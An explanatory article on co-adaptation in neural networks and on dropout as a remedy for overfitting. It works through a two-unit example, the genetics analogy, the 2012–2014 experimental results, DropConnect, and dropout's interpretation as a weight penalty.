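# Co-adaptation in deep networks, and dropout and structured dropout as remedies for overfitting

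## What co-adaptation is and how it can cause overfitting

Parts of a neural network are co-adapted when one part is useful only in the presence of particular others. These parts may be single units, whole layers or parallel paths. A co-adapted network can fit its training examples closely and still make poor predictions on new ones. Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto put this idea forward in 2012 as the reason for dropout, a training method that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. Later methods remove larger pieces, such as regions of an image, paths or layers. It is harder to determine whether these methods work by preventing co-adaptation than whether they work at all.

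### Networks, training and overfitting

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The result is the unit's activation, which is passed to the next layer. The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers. Their units are also called feature detectors because a hidden unit in an image classifier, for example, may respond to an edge or a pen stroke.

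Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent. For each weight, it computes the slope of the error, which is how much the error would change if that weight alone moved slightly. It then moves all the weights at the same time, each by a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this on the next batch of examples. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) trained networks for 3,000 epochs on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, so each network trained on every image thousands of times.

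A network overfits when its error is very low on the training examples (the training error) but high on examples kept out of training (the test error). Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, attribute this to sampling noise. A limited training set contains many complicated relationships between inputs and answers that exist only because of which examples happened to be included, and a flexible enough network will fit those along with the real ones. Networks usually are flexible enough. One of the digit classifiers in the paper had more than 65 million weights and was trained on 60,000 images.

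A regulariser is anything added to training to lower the error on new data rather than on the training data. Examples include early stopping, which ends training when performance on a held-out set begins to get worse, and weight decay, which shrinks every weight towards zero at each update. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained networks also helps, but it multiplies the amount of computation.

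Overfitting does not require co-adaptation. A single unit can overfit on its own if it has more weights than there are training examples. Hinton and colleagues were writing about large networks with many hidden units, in which many different weight settings usually fit a small training set almost perfectly but make different predictions on new data. They argued that almost all of these settings do worse on new data than on the training data because training has tuned the feature detectors to work well together on the training data but not on the test data.

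### How gradient descent produces dependence between units

Srivastava and colleagues base their explanation of co-adaptation on the fact that the slope for each weight depends on the current values of all the other weights. The slope shows how a weight should change to reduce the final error "given what all other units are doing". If one unit makes a mistake, the quickest way to reduce the error may be to change a second unit so that it cancels the mistake, leaving the first unit as it was.

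*The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture* identified a related problem in 1989, which it called the "moving target problem". Because all the weights change at once, each hidden unit faces a constantly changing environment and takes a long time to settle into a useful role, which slows training. The 2012 argument starts from the same simultaneous change but concerns the roles the units end up learning.

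A made-up example with two units shows the mechanism. The network should predict a number s. Unit 1 outputs s + n, the right answer plus some noise. In the training sample, unit 2 happens to output exactly the same n, but on new data it outputs a different noise term, n′. The quantities s, n and n′ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The prediction is a times unit 1's output plus b times unit 2's output, and training finds a and b.

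In training, the prediction misses s by (a − 1)s + (a + b)n, so the mean squared error is

(a − 1)² + (a + b)².

The weights (1, −1) bring this to exactly 0, because unit 2 subtracts the noise that unit 1 added. On new data the two noises no longer match, and the mean squared error is

(a − 1)² + a² + b²,

which at (1, −1) comes to 2. A network that always answered 0 would have an error of only 1. Unit 1 alone, with weight 1/2, gives an error of 0.5 in training and 0.5 on new data, and no choice of a and b does better than that on new data.

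Gradient descent nevertheless goes to (1, −1). The slope for a is 2(a − 1) + 2(a + b), and the slope for b is 2(a + b). If both weights start at zero, the slope for b is also zero, since unit 2 by itself carries no information about s, and only a moves at first. Once a is positive, some of unit 1's noise reaches the prediction, the slope for b becomes positive, and b goes negative to cancel the noise. Without unit 2, a would stop at 1/2, beyond which the added noise would outweigh the benefit of more signal. Because unit 2 cancels the noise, a keeps rising and b keeps falling until they reach (1, −1). If the steps are small, the error on new data falls from 1 to about 0.53 early on and then climbs towards 2, while the training error falls throughout.

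That curve is typical of overfitting, and early stopping or weight decay would have reduced it. Adding a penalty of a² + b² to the training error moves the best weights to (0.4, −0.2), which give an error of 0.56 on new data. Neither remedy targets dependence between units, so a method can reduce the damage from co-adaptation without being designed to. A method's success is therefore weak evidence about which problem it solved.

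The example illustrates the mechanism but does not show that real networks overfit this way. An exact match between one unit's output and another's noise is an exaggerated simplification, but a large network has many pairs and groups of units, and partial matches among them could occur by chance when the training set is small.

Hinton and colleagues give a less artificial case by comparing two older classification methods, naive Bayes and logistic regression. Naive Bayes fits each input feature to the answer separately and then combines the results, while logistic regression fits all the features jointly, so that each works well in the context of the others. Naive Bayes often performs better when training data are very scarce, though joint fitting can express more. Separate fitting would also help in the artificial example, where it would give the two weights their best values for new data,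 1/2 and 0.

### Harmful dependence and ordinary cooperation

Suppose unit 2 carried the same n as unit 1 on new data too, for example because both units were picking up the same glare in a photograph. The weights (1, −1) would then give zero error everywhere, even though unit 2 would still be useless without unit 1. Dependence is therefore harmful only when it rests on a coincidence in the training sample, and one cannot tell from the weights alone whether it does.

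Units in any network with hidden layers must work together. A unit that responds to wheels, for example, is of little use unless later units combine its output with that of other units. The 2012 definition allows for this by targeting "complex" co-adaptation, in which a feature detector helps only in the context of several other specific detectors. But neither the 2012 paper nor its 2014 successor gives a numerical threshold for when co-adaptation becomes too complex.

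In *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015) used a definition of co-adaptation that is easier to measure, in which hidden units become highly correlated because they rely on one another to perform some function that helps fit the training data. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and measured the gap between training and validation accuracy and the overall covariance between hidden activations. Both shrank with more training data and with dropout. Cogswell and colleagues said it was an open question whether the relationship is causal.

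Correlation also differs from dependence. Two units that are exact copies correlate perfectly, yet each is useful without the other. Two uncorrelated units can both be necessary if the answer depends on a combination of what they detect. A study that measures only correlation could therefore miss co-adaptation in the original sense, or report it where units are only duplicates. In the two-unit example, the definitions happen to agree because the units have a correlation of about 0.7 in training and none on new data.

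### Units, layers and paths

The dependence described so far is between units of the same layer. Researchers have since applied the term "co-adaptation" to larger parts of a network, and the evidence that it is harmful varies considerably depending on the part.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) ran the main experiment on co-adaptation between successive layers in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*. They trained an eight-layer image classifier on about 645,000 photographs in 500 classes. Then they kept the first few layers fixed, replaced the rest with random weights, and retrained only the replaced layers on the same photographs. If the features in the lower layers were useful on their own, the new upper layers should have recovered the original accuracy. They recovered it with one or two layers fixed. Accuracy was lower with three to six fixed, most clearly with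 four and five, and nearly returned to its original level with seven. When the lower layers could also change during retraining, the drop in accuracy disappeared. The researchers concluded that the middle layers contained "fragile co-adapted features", which gradient descent could find by training the layers together but could not recover by retraining the upper layers alone.

The layers did depend on each other, but the network was not overfitting. The accuracies are for held-out images, and the jointly trained network did well on them, with 62.5% correct. The harm came from separating layers that had been trained together. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) uses the term in a similar way for a network's internal code and its readout, the map that turns the code into an answer. Training found a readout that a fresh supervised fit on the same data, with a standard range of settings,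 did not reach. On an untrained code, the same kind of fit easily beat the network's own readout. The search over settings may have been too coarse, or the fit may have had a slightly different objective, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. The trained pairing is not a defect under either one.

Parallel paths are closer to the two-unit example. *FractalNet* (Larsson, Maire and Shakhnarovich, 2016) describes networks in which paths of different lengths run side by side and meet at joins that average their outputs. One path can then serve as an anchor while another supplies a corrective term, just as unit 2 corrected unit 1. The paper describes this configuration as prone to overfitting, but only in passing, as a motive for randomly dropping paths. It also compares its networks with residual networks, or ResNets, which use anchor and correction deliberately,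 because each block passes its input through unchanged and adds a learned correction to it. ResNets are a successful design, so a corrective path is evidently not harmful in itself.

### Co-adapted genes and conspiracies

The word comes from evolutionary biology, where genes are co-adapted if their variants work well together. *Puzzles in modern biology. I. Male sterility, failure reveals design* describes a case much like that of the two units. Males do not pass on their mitochondria, so a mitochondrial mutation that damages only male fertility can spread unopposed. Other genes, which come from both parents, then evolve to repress the damage. Males within the species stay fertile, but a male hybrid between two species may inherit the damaging gene without its matching repressor and be sterile.

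Sexual reproduction constantly breaks up such combinations, since each parent passes on only half of its genes. This disadvantage is usually called the recombination load (*The existence of species rests on a metastable equilibrium*), and it is an old puzzle why nearly all complex organisms reproduce sexually despite it. In *A mixability theory for the role of sex in evolution*, Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2008) proposed that breaking up combinations is an integral part of the benefit of sex. In their simulations, selection under sex favoured gene variants (alleles) that perform well across many different combinations, a property they named mixability.

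Simons Foundation's *Why Sex?* (2010) illustrates the theory with two genes, A and B, each with three variants. A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 each have a fitness of 7, but A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 each have a fitness of only 1. A3 with B3 has a fitness of 6, and any other combination that includes A3 or B3 has a fitness of 4.

When organisms reproduce asexually, offspring inherit whole combinations of alleles, so the pairs with fitness 7, A1B1 and A2B2, come to dominate. Sexual reproduction breaks up these pairs, and A1 often ends up with B2, where fitness is 1. A1's average fitness across the three possible partners is 4, compared with about 4.7 for A3, so A3 and B3 prevail over the generations. The population then has a fitness of 6 instead of 7, but its alleles work reasonably well with any partner.

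Biologists found the theory interesting but did not treat it as settled. Sean Rice of Texas Tech University told the Simons Foundation that it was probably only part of the explanation, since sex also brings new combinations into a population faster than mutation does. *Sex as an Algorithm*, a later review by proponents of mixability, reports that experts still do not agree on what makes sex so advantageous.

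Hinton and colleagues applied the idea to networks in the last paragraph of their 2012 paper. They wrote that a function that depends on a large set of co-adapted genes is less robust than the same function achieved in several alternative ways, each using only a few genes, even if each way is less than optimal. Having several alternatives makes small changes in the environment less likely to cause a large loss of fitness, which they identified with overfitting. If units correspond to genes and new data to a new environment, the same argument supports training each unit among randomly changing partners.

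The match is imperfect, because overfitting happens without any change in the environment, even when the new data come from the same source as the old. A closer parallel came later, in *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution* (Vasylenko, Feldman and Livnat, 2020), which simulated populations too small to contain more than a fraction of the possible genotypes. Because sex combines alleles at random, an allele's success in the combinations that exist predicts its success in those that do not, much as a random sample supports a conclusion about a whole population. The effect was slight for an allele with a 1% advantage. With 16 genes, selection favoured the better allele 58% of the time after testing 4.3% of the genotypes. Larger advantages gave more reliable results.

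Hinton has also argued in the opposite direction, from machine learning to biology. The abstract of one of his talks, in insideHPC's *Brains, Sex, and Machine Learning* (2015), presents the machine-learning result as strong support for the theory of sex. That overstates the support, because the success of a training method shows that random shuffling can be useful in one kind of system, but not why animals and plants shuffle their genes.

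Srivastava and colleagues also compared co-adaptation to a large conspiracy. They suggested that ten conspiracies of five people each are probably a better way to create havoc than one conspiracy of fifty in which everyone must play their part correctly. The large plan can work well with plenty of rehearsal and unchanged conditions, but the small ones are more likely to work if conditions change. Rehearsal corresponds to the training set, and carrying out the plan corresponds to new data. As an illustration, if each person independently gets their part right 95% of the time, the plan for fifty succeeds about 8% of the time and each plan for five about 77%. The comparison assumes that five people are enough to do the job, so it doesn't apply to a task that needs all fifty.

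## The first dropout experiments, 2012 to 2014

Dropout removes a random selection of units at every training step, so the other units present with any given unit keep changing. In the two-unit example, whenever dropout removes unit 2, the noise from unit 1 reaches the prediction uncorrected and the mean squared error rises from 0 to 1. Gradient descent therefore no longer settles on the weights (1, −1). Between 2012 and 2014, Hinton's group tried dropout on handwritten digits, speech, photographs, news articles and genetic data, and it lowered the error every time. Many of their comparisons changed other things as well, so the headline figures often overstate the effect of dropout alone.

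### The algorithm

Dropout is a small change to ordinary gradient descent. As Srivastava and colleagues describe it, each update goes as follows:

1. For each example in the batch, draw a random mask with one entry per unit. An entry is 0 with a probability equal to the drop rate, and otherwise 1. The usual drop rates were 0.5 for hidden units and 0.2 for inputs.
2. Run the example forward through the network, multiplying each unit's activation by its mask entry. Units with a 0 pass nothing on, which leaves a smaller, "thinned" network.
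3. Work backwards through the same thinned network to find the slope of the error for each weight. A weight into or out of a dropped unit gets a slope of zero for this example.
4. Average the slopes over the batch, update the weights, and draw new masks for the next batch.

A network with n units has 2ⁿ possible masks, so training uses only a tiny fraction of them and rarely repeats one. But all the thinned networks share one set of weights, so a weight that changes under one mask keeps its new value under all the others. One can therefore also view dropout as a way to average a very large number of networks with little computation.

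Drawing a separate mask for each example seems to matter. In *Regularization of Neural Networks using DropConnect*, Wan, Zeiler and colleagues (2013) used a variant of dropout that removes individual connections. They found that using one mask for a whole batch of 128 examples did not regularise the network enough.

After training, the network uses all its units so that its predictions are not random. Each layer then receives more input than it did in training, so the method has to compensate.

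### One layer in numbers

Suppose four hidden units have activations 2, 1, 3 and 4, and feed a unit in the next layer through weights 1, −2, 1 and 0.5. Their contributions are 2, −2, 3 and 2, which add up to 5. (The constant is zero here.)

With a drop rate of 0.5, the mask (1, 0, 0, 1) keeps the first and fourth activations and sets the other two to zero, so the sum is 4. The mask (0, 1, 1, 0) does the reverse, and the sum is 1. The average over all 16 masks is 2.5, half of the full sum, because each contribution is present in half of the masks.

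The backward pass uses the same mask. If the slope of the error with respect to the sum is 0.1, the slopes for the four weights under the first mask are 0.1 × (2, 0, 0, 4), or (0.2, 0, 0, 0.4), so this example has no effect on the weights of units 2 and 3.

The original method compensates at test time by multiplying every outgoing weight by the keep probability, which is 1 minus the drop rate. Here the weights become 0.5, −1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the sum is 2.5, equal to the training average. Inverted dropout instead divides the surviving activations by the keep probability during training and changes nothing at test time. Under the first mask, the activations become (4, 0, 0, 8).

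| Input to the next unit | Original scaling | Inverted dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Training, units 1 and 4 kept | 4 | 8 |
| Training, average over all masks | 2.5 | 5 |
| Test, all units present | 2.5 | 5 |

The two versions are equivalent if one scales the learning rate and starting weights to match. Most current libraries use the inverted version, according to *M38*, a page of course notes from Dalhousie University, and PyTorch's documentation describes its dropout function this way. In the 2014 paper, p is the probability of keeping a unit, while in PyTorch it is the probability of dropping one.

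Either way, the match is exact only for the sum, before the unit applies its non-linear function. Suppose the receiving unit is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative sums into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Of the 16 masks, only the one that keeps unit 2 alone gives a negative sum, −2. The ReLU turns that into 0, which raises the average output in training from 2.5 to 2.625, but the test network still outputs 2.5.

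To see whether such discrepancies matter, Srivastava and colleagues classified MNIST digits by averaging the predictions of many random thinned networks. Averaging about 50 networks per image matched the accuracy of the single rescaled network. Larger samples did slightly better, but by well under one standard deviation, so on this task the approximation loses almost no accuracy.

### The training recipe

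Training with dropout is noisy because each slope comes from a different thinned network, and many of the slopes cancel out. The 2014 paper therefore recommends a learning rate, which sets the size of each step, 10 to 100 times higher than the best one for the same network without dropout. It also recommends a momentum of 0.95 to 0.99, compared with a typical 0.9 without dropout. Momentum is the fraction of the previous update carried over into the next, and a high value averages out some of the noise.

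For MNIST, Hinton and colleagues started with a learning rate of 10 and multiplied it by 0.998 after every epoch, so it was about 3.7 after 500 epochs and 0.02 after 3,000. Momentum rose from 0.5 to 0.99 over the first 500 epochs. Their update also multiplies the learning rate by 1 minus the momentum, so the starting rate is less extreme than it looks, though still high.

Large steps can make weights grow out of control. The group prevented this with a max-norm constraint, which limits the length of each hidden unit's incoming weight vector. If a unit has incoming weights (3, 4), the length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. With a limit of 4, training multiplies both weights by 0.8, giving (2.4, 3.2). Unlike weight decay, max-norm doesn't shrink weight vectors that are within the limit. The 2012 MNIST networks had a limit of 15 on the squared length, or about 3.9 on the length, and the 2014 paper gives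 3 to 4 as typical.

Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the max-norm constraint and dropout noise work well together. In their proposed explanation, the constraint makes very large steps safe, the noise moves training into regions of the weights that it would otherwise not reach, and the falling learning rate lets training settle. They did not test this explanation separately.

Max-norm lowers the test error even without dropout, so comparing a plain network with one that uses the whole recipe overstates the effect of dropout. One experiment in the 2014 paper separates the two effects. It trained the same MNIST network, with three hidden layers of 1,024, 1,024 and 2,048 ReLUs, under six kinds of regularisation, and chose the settings for each on a validation set.

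| Regulariser | Test error on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1.62% |
| Weight decay, plus a penalty on absolute weights late in training | 1.60% |
| Weight decay, plus a penalty that keeps most activations low | 1.55% |
| Max-norm | 1.35% |
| Dropout and weight decay | 1.25% |
| Dropout and max-norm | 1.05% |

Going from weight decay to the full recipe of max-norm and dropout lowers the error by 0.57 percentage points, of which max-norm alone accounts for 0.27. Adding dropout lowers the error by 0.30 points with max-norm, or 30 of the 10,000 test images, and by 0.37 points with weight decay. The paper gives no spread over repeated runs for this experiment, but ten runs of a similar two-layer network with dropout had a standard deviation of only 0.04 points, so a difference of 0.30 is unlikely to be an accident of training.

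### The 2012 results

The first paper reported these error rates:

| Task | Without dropout | With dropout | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 1.60% | 1.30%, or 1.10% with input dropout | Baseline from earlier work; max-norm and the new learning schedule |
| TIMIT, speech | 22.7% | 19.7% | Learning rate ten times higher with dropout |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in 10 classes | 16.6% | 15.6% | One extra layer with dropout |
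| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes | 48.6% | 42.4% | Two extra layers with dropout |
| Reuters, news articles in 50 classes | 31.05% | 29.62% | None reported |

The MNIST baseline of 160 errors was the best published result for a standard network without aids such as distorted copies of the training images or layers designed for images. Hinton and colleagues trained four networks with two or three hidden layers of 800 to 2,000 units. Dropping half of the hidden units reduced the errors to about 130, and dropping 20% of the pixels as well reduced them to about 110. Since the baseline came from another group's network, one cannot tell from these figures how much of the gain was due to dropout.

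Wan and colleagues ran a better control a year later. They trained networks with two layers of 800 units, used the same learning schedule and momentum of 0.9 with and without dropout, and averaged the error over five networks. With ReLUs, dropout lowered the error from 1.62% to 1.28%. With sigmoid units, whose output lies between 0 and 1, it lowered the error from 1.78% to 1.38%. With tanh units, whose output lies between −1 and 1, the error fell only from 1.65% to 1.58%. So dropout works on MNIST without the special schedule, though how well depends on the type of unit.

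The 2012 paper also contains a comparison that isolates the effect of dropout better than its headline result does. Hinton and colleagues pretrained networks to model the digit images without labels, then trained them to classify the digits. For five pretrained networks of the same kind, ordinary training gave 103, 97, 94, 93 and 88 errors. Dropout gave 83, 79, 78, 78 and 77, so its worst result was better than the best one without it. Neither a large learning rate nor a max-norm constraint can explain the gain, because these dropout runs used a small learning rate and no such constraint, to preserve what the networks had learned in pretraining.

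TIMIT contains recordings of 630 American English speakers, each reading ten sentences. The network took 21 short, overlapping slices of sound as input and classified the middle one, and a separate program then turned those classifications into the most likely sequence of speech sounds. The versions with and without dropout both started from pretrained weights. The gain of 3 percentage points is for a four-layer network. The 2014 paper also lists an eight-layer network that had a lower error rate without dropout, 20.7%. Dropout reduced that to 19.7%, the same as for the four-layer network, so the gain was 1 point.

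On ImageNet, the network with dropout had two large, fully connected layers that the baseline lacked, according to the paper's appendix. In a fully connected layer, every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. Hinton and colleagues left these layers out of the baseline because they caused serious overfitting and made its results worse. The 6.2-point improvement is therefore the joint effect of dropout and a larger network. The experiment fairly compares the best system with dropout to the best without it, but it doesn't measure the effect of dropout on a fixed network. The CIFAR-10 comparison has the same problem on a smaller scale.

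For speech and both photograph datasets, the group tried many architectures and kept the one that did best with dropout on validation data. A different architecture might have suited ordinary training better, so this choice also favours dropout.

Reuters has the smallest relative improvement in the table, with dropout removing about 5% of the errors. The network received the counts of 2,000 common words in each article and had to pick one of 50 topics. It trained on more than 200,000 articles, and Srivastava and colleagues later suggested that overfitting was not a very serious problem with that much data.

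### The 2014 results

Srivastava and colleagues answered the objection about architecture in their longer 2014 paper, at least for MNIST. They trained six networks, with two, three or four hidden layers of 1,024 or 2,048 units, and kept all other settings fixed. The test errors formed two separate clusters, a lower one with dropout and a higher one without, so the benefit did not depend on a particular choice of depth or width.

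They also tested dropout more widely in convolutional networks. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so it has far fewer weights than a fully connected layer of similar size. The 2012 paper had argued that dropout is much less useful in convolutional layers because they have less capacity to overfit, but in 2014 adding it to them reduced error substantially. On CIFAR-100, the error fell from 43.48% without dropout to 41.26% with dropout in the fully connected layers only, and to 37.20% with dropout in all layers. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 15.60%, 14.32% and 12.61%, although another group had already reached 14.98% without dropout by searching automatically for better settings.

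On SVHN, a dataset of about 600,000 images of house numbers from Google Street View, dropout in the fully connected layers reduced the error from 3.95% to 3.02%, and dropout in all layers reduced it to 2.55%. Srivastava and colleagues argue that dropout in the lower layers helps by adding noise to the inputs of the fully connected layers, which keeps those layers from overfitting.

Part of that second step, from 3.02% to 2.55%, may have come from a change in the network. Srivastava's master's thesis, *Improving Neural Networks with Dropout* (2013), already reports the first two figures, 3.95% and 3.02%, along with 2.78% for dropout in all layers. The network in the thesis had 64, 64 and 128 filters in its three convolutional layers. The one in the 2014 paper had 96, 128 and 256, with higher drop rates in two of those layers. If the 3.02% comes from the older network, as its appearance in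 the thesis suggests, then only about half of the improvement, from 3.02% to 2.78%, came before the network changed.

The most famous result is the hardest to attribute to dropout. Convolutional networks trained with dropout won the 2012 ImageNet competition with a top-5 error of about 16%, the share of images for which the correct label was not among the five best guesses. The best systems built on standard, hand-designed image features had an error of about 26%. The two approaches to vision were entirely different, and dropout was only one part of the winning one.

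Dropout lost one of the comparisons in the 2014 paper. When a cell copies a gene into RNA, it can include or skip certain segments, and the task was to predict from 1,014 features of the RNA what happens to a segment in four types of mouse tissue. There were only about 2,900 training examples. The score, in bits, is higher for better predictions:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Neural network with early stopping | 440 |
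| Regression on a reduced set of features | 463 |
| Support vector machine on a reduced set of features | 487 |
| Neural network with dropout | 567 |
| Bayesian neural network | 623 |

A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many possible weight settings, giving more influence to those that fit the data well and were plausible before the data were seen. Dropout gives all its thinned networks equal influence. In this comparison, dropout closed about 70% of the performance gap between early stopping and the Bayesian method. Srivastava and colleagues had expected dropout to do worse than the Bayesian network, because Bayesian networks do well when data are scarce, and they wanted to measure how much worse.

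The Bayesian method requires a lot of computation. *AVISPA*, a later web tool for predicting splicing, used an ensemble of 5,000 sampled models, with about 20 hidden units for the tissue-dependent predictions. The dropout network had two layers of 1,024 units and needed only one pass per prediction. But training with dropout typically takes two to three times as long as training the same network without it. The 2012 ImageNet network took about four days to train, compared with two for the smaller baseline.

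In a late addition to the paper, the group replaced the mask of zeros and ones with random multipliers from a normal distribution with mean 1. At the equivalent of a 0.5 drop rate, the multipliers have a standard deviation of 1. This noise distorts every activation but almost never removes one. It did slightly better than ordinary dropout on MNIST (0.95% test error against 1.08%, over ten runs) and about the same on CIFAR-10 (12.5% against 12.6%). Making other units unreliable without removing them therefore seems to be enough to get the benefit of dropout.

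### DropConnect

Wan and colleagues introduced DropConnect, a variant that removes individual weights. Suppose the four units in the earlier example feed two units in the next layer. If dropout removes unit 1, neither receiving unit gets its activation. DropConnect draws a separate random number for each of the eight connections, so unit 1's activation may reach one receiving unit and not the other. Between two layers of 800 units, dropout draws 800 random numbers per example and DropConnect draws 640,000.

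Wan and colleagues also replaced the test-time rescaling, which they considered mathematically unjustified, particularly for ReLUs. Their method approximates the sum reaching each unit with a normal distribution of the same mean and variance, draws 1,000 samples from it, applies the non-linear function to each, and averages the results. In the four-unit example, the mean is 2.5 and the variance is 0.25 × (4 + 4 + 9 + 4) = 5.25. After a ReLU, the average is about 2.66, closer to the exact 2.625 than the 2.5 that rescaling gives. On MNIST, this sampling improved DropConnect's results but not dropout's.

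Neither dropout nor DropConnect was consistently better. In the controlled MNIST experiment, DropConnect had the lower error with ReLUs (1.20% against 1.28%) and tanh units (1.36% against 1.58%), while dropout had the lower error with sigmoid units (1.38% against 1.55%). On CIFAR-10, a small network had an error of 23.5% with neither method, 19.7% with dropout and 18.7% with DropConnect. On NORB, a set of images of toy-like 3D objects on cluttered backgrounds, dropout had a slightly lower error than DropConnect (3.96% against 4.14%).

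With a larger CIFAR-10 network and randomly cropped and flipped training images, dropout did not make individual networks more accurate. Their average error was 11.18% without dropout, 11.52% with it and 11.10% with DropConnect. When five networks voted, the error was 10.22% without dropout, 9.83% with it and 9.41% with DropConnect. Dropout had apparently made the networks' errors less alike, so voting removed more of them.

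The paper also derives an upper limit on the network's complexity, meaning its capacity to fit arbitrary patterns. The limit is proportional to the keep probability and also applies to dropout. A higher drop rate lowers this limit but is not always better, because a network that drops everything learns nothing. In the MNIST experiments, both methods did best at a drop rate of around 0.5.

DropConnect trained even more slowly than dropout and needed special code. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and a batch of 128, the masks would have taken up 8 gigabytes at the usual 32 bits per entry, so Wan and colleagues stored each entry as a single bit, which reduced the total to 256 megabytes. Some researchers still work on the idea. *Dynamic DropConnect* (2025) adapts the choice of connections during training and compares the result with both dropout and the original DropConnect.

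### Drop rate and amount of data

Srivastava and colleagues varied the drop rate on MNIST in a network with three hidden layers of 2,048 units. The test error was roughly flat for drop rates between 0.2 and 0.6. It rose as the rate approached 0, where overfitting returned. At high rates, both test and training error rose because the network underfit, with too few units remaining at each step to learn the task.

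A wider network can partly make up for a high drop rate. In a second experiment, the group changed the width along with the drop rate so that on average 256 units survived in each of the first two layers and 512 in the third. At a drop rate of 0.9, the error was 1.7%, compared with 2.7% in the first experiment. The best drop rate was now about 0.4, and 0.5 was nearly as good. The paper uses this reasoning to give a rule of thumb that if n units are best without dropout, a dropout network should have at least n divided by the keep probability, which is 2n at a drop rate of 0.5.

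Dropout helped most on training sets of intermediate size. The group trained one MNIST architecture on random subsets of 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000 images, with drop rates of 0.5 for hidden units and 0.2 for inputs. Dropout gave no improvement with 100 or 500 images, because the network had enough weights to memorise them despite the noise. As the subsets got larger, the gain grew and then shrank. The group did not vary the architecture or the drop rates, so dropout might still have helped at 100 images with a smaller network or a different rate.

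Wan and colleagues showed more clearly that dropout helps less when the training set is large, because they enlarged the training set artificially without changing the task. They used a small convolutional network on MNIST. With the original images, dropout lowered the error from 0.77% to 0.59%. With randomly cropped images, dropout lowered the error from 0.50% to 0.39%, and with images that were also rotated and rescaled, from 0.30% to 0.28%, a change smaller than the variation between runs. The altered copies had already removed most of the overfitting that dropout could have prevented.

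The two groups' results differ on SVHN. Wan and colleagues got 2.26% error without dropout, 2.25% with it and 2.23% with DropConnect, and attributed the lack of any difference to the large training set. But Srivastava and colleagues used essentially the same 600,000 images and reported a large gain, so size alone cannot explain both results. A more likely explanation is that Wan and colleagues had a better baseline, since they cropped, rotated and rescaled the images, normalised their contrast and used a different network. Even without dropout, their network made fewer errors than Srivastava and colleagues' network with dropout in every layer, which had 2.55% error.

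A recent benchmark also suggests that dropout's effect depends heavily on the baseline. *Regularisation in neural networks* (Opperman, Bosman and Malan, 2026) tested dropout on five image datasets and five numerical datasets, with 15 training runs for each. Dropout gave a statistically significant improvement on only two of the ten. On a liver cirrhosis dataset, the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1, rose from 0.911 to 0.925. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.740 to 0.477.

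The design of this benchmark put dropout at a disadvantage, much as the 2012 design had favoured it. Opperman and colleagues chose the architecture, learning rate and number of epochs for the network without dropout, and then tuned only the drop rates. They also dropped whole channels in the convolutional layers, which removes more information at once than dropping single units. The 2014 advice was to use a wider network, a higher learning rate and longer training with dropout. Their figures are a good reason for caution when adding dropout to a network already tuned without it, as many people do.

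## Mathematical accounts of what dropout does, 2013 to 2025

Hinton's group attributed dropout's success to reduced co-adaptation. Since 2013, other researchers have described dropout as a penalty on the weights, an average over many networks, a preference for redundant units, and a source of noise in the updates. These accounts start from the algorithm, so they apply whether or not the units in real networks depend on each other in harmful ways. Some restate the co-adaptation explanation in exact terms, while others give co-adaptation little role.

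### Dropout as a penalty on the weights

The simplest case is linear regression, which predicts a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose inverted dropout removes each input with probability q and divides the survivors by 1 − q. A term wx in the sum then becomes 0 with probability q and wx/(1 − q) otherwise. Its mean is still wx, and its variance is

(wx)²/(1 − q) − (wx)² = (wx)² × q/(1 − q).

Dropout removes inputs independently, so the variances of the terms add up. The expected squared error of a noisy prediction is the squared error of its mean plus its variance. Dropout training therefore minimises

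ordinary training error + q/(1 − q) × (w₁² × mean of x₁² + w₂² × mean of x₂² + …).

The second part is weight decay with each squared weight scaled by the mean square of its input. The factor q/(1 − q) is 0.25 at a drop rate q of 0.2, 1 at 0.5 and 9 at 0.9.

In the two-unit example, unit 1 outputs the right answer plus noise and unit 2 outputs the same noise, so their mean squares are 2 and 1. At a drop rate of 0.5, training minimises

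(a − 1)² + (a + b)² + 2a² + b².

Dropout raises the loss of the co-adapted weights (1, −1) from 0 to 3 and moves the minimum to (2/7, −1/7), where the loss is 0.71. With both units present, the new weights have a training error of 0.53. Their error on new data is 0.61, compared with 2 for the co-adapted weights.

Dropout thus removes the fragile solution, but it also shrinks useful weights. If the network had only unit 1, a drop rate of 0.5 would reduce its weight from the ideal 1/2 to 1/4 and raise the error on new data from 0.5 to 0.625. With both units, no drop rate brings the error on new data below about 0.58, whereas ordinary weight decay reaches 0.56. Dropout does slightly worse here because it penalizes the useful unit's weight twice as heavily as the noise unit's.

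The penalty is also the same for a coincidence in the training data as for a real regularity. If both units picked up the same glare on new data too, (1, −1) would be correct everywhere, but dropout would still give it a penalty of 3 and raise the error on new data from 0 to 0.53.

*Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (Li, Schmidt-Hieber and Wu, 2024) gives the solution in a form closer to the 2012 argument. Ordinary regression accounts for the overlap between each pair of inputs, meaning the average of their product. Dropout regression solves the same equations with each overlap multiplied by the keep probability. In the example, this reduces the overlap from 1 to 0.5 and gives the solution (4/7, −2/7), which test-time scaling halves to (2/7, −1/7). As the drop rate approaches 1, the overlap approaches 0 and the weights before scaling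 approach (1/2, 0), the values found by fitting each unit separately.

In linear regression, then, the penalty and the co-adaptation explanation describe the same calculation. Dropout moves the solution from fitting the weights jointly towards fitting each one separately, as in the comparison of logistic regression with naive Bayes, and then shrinks the result.

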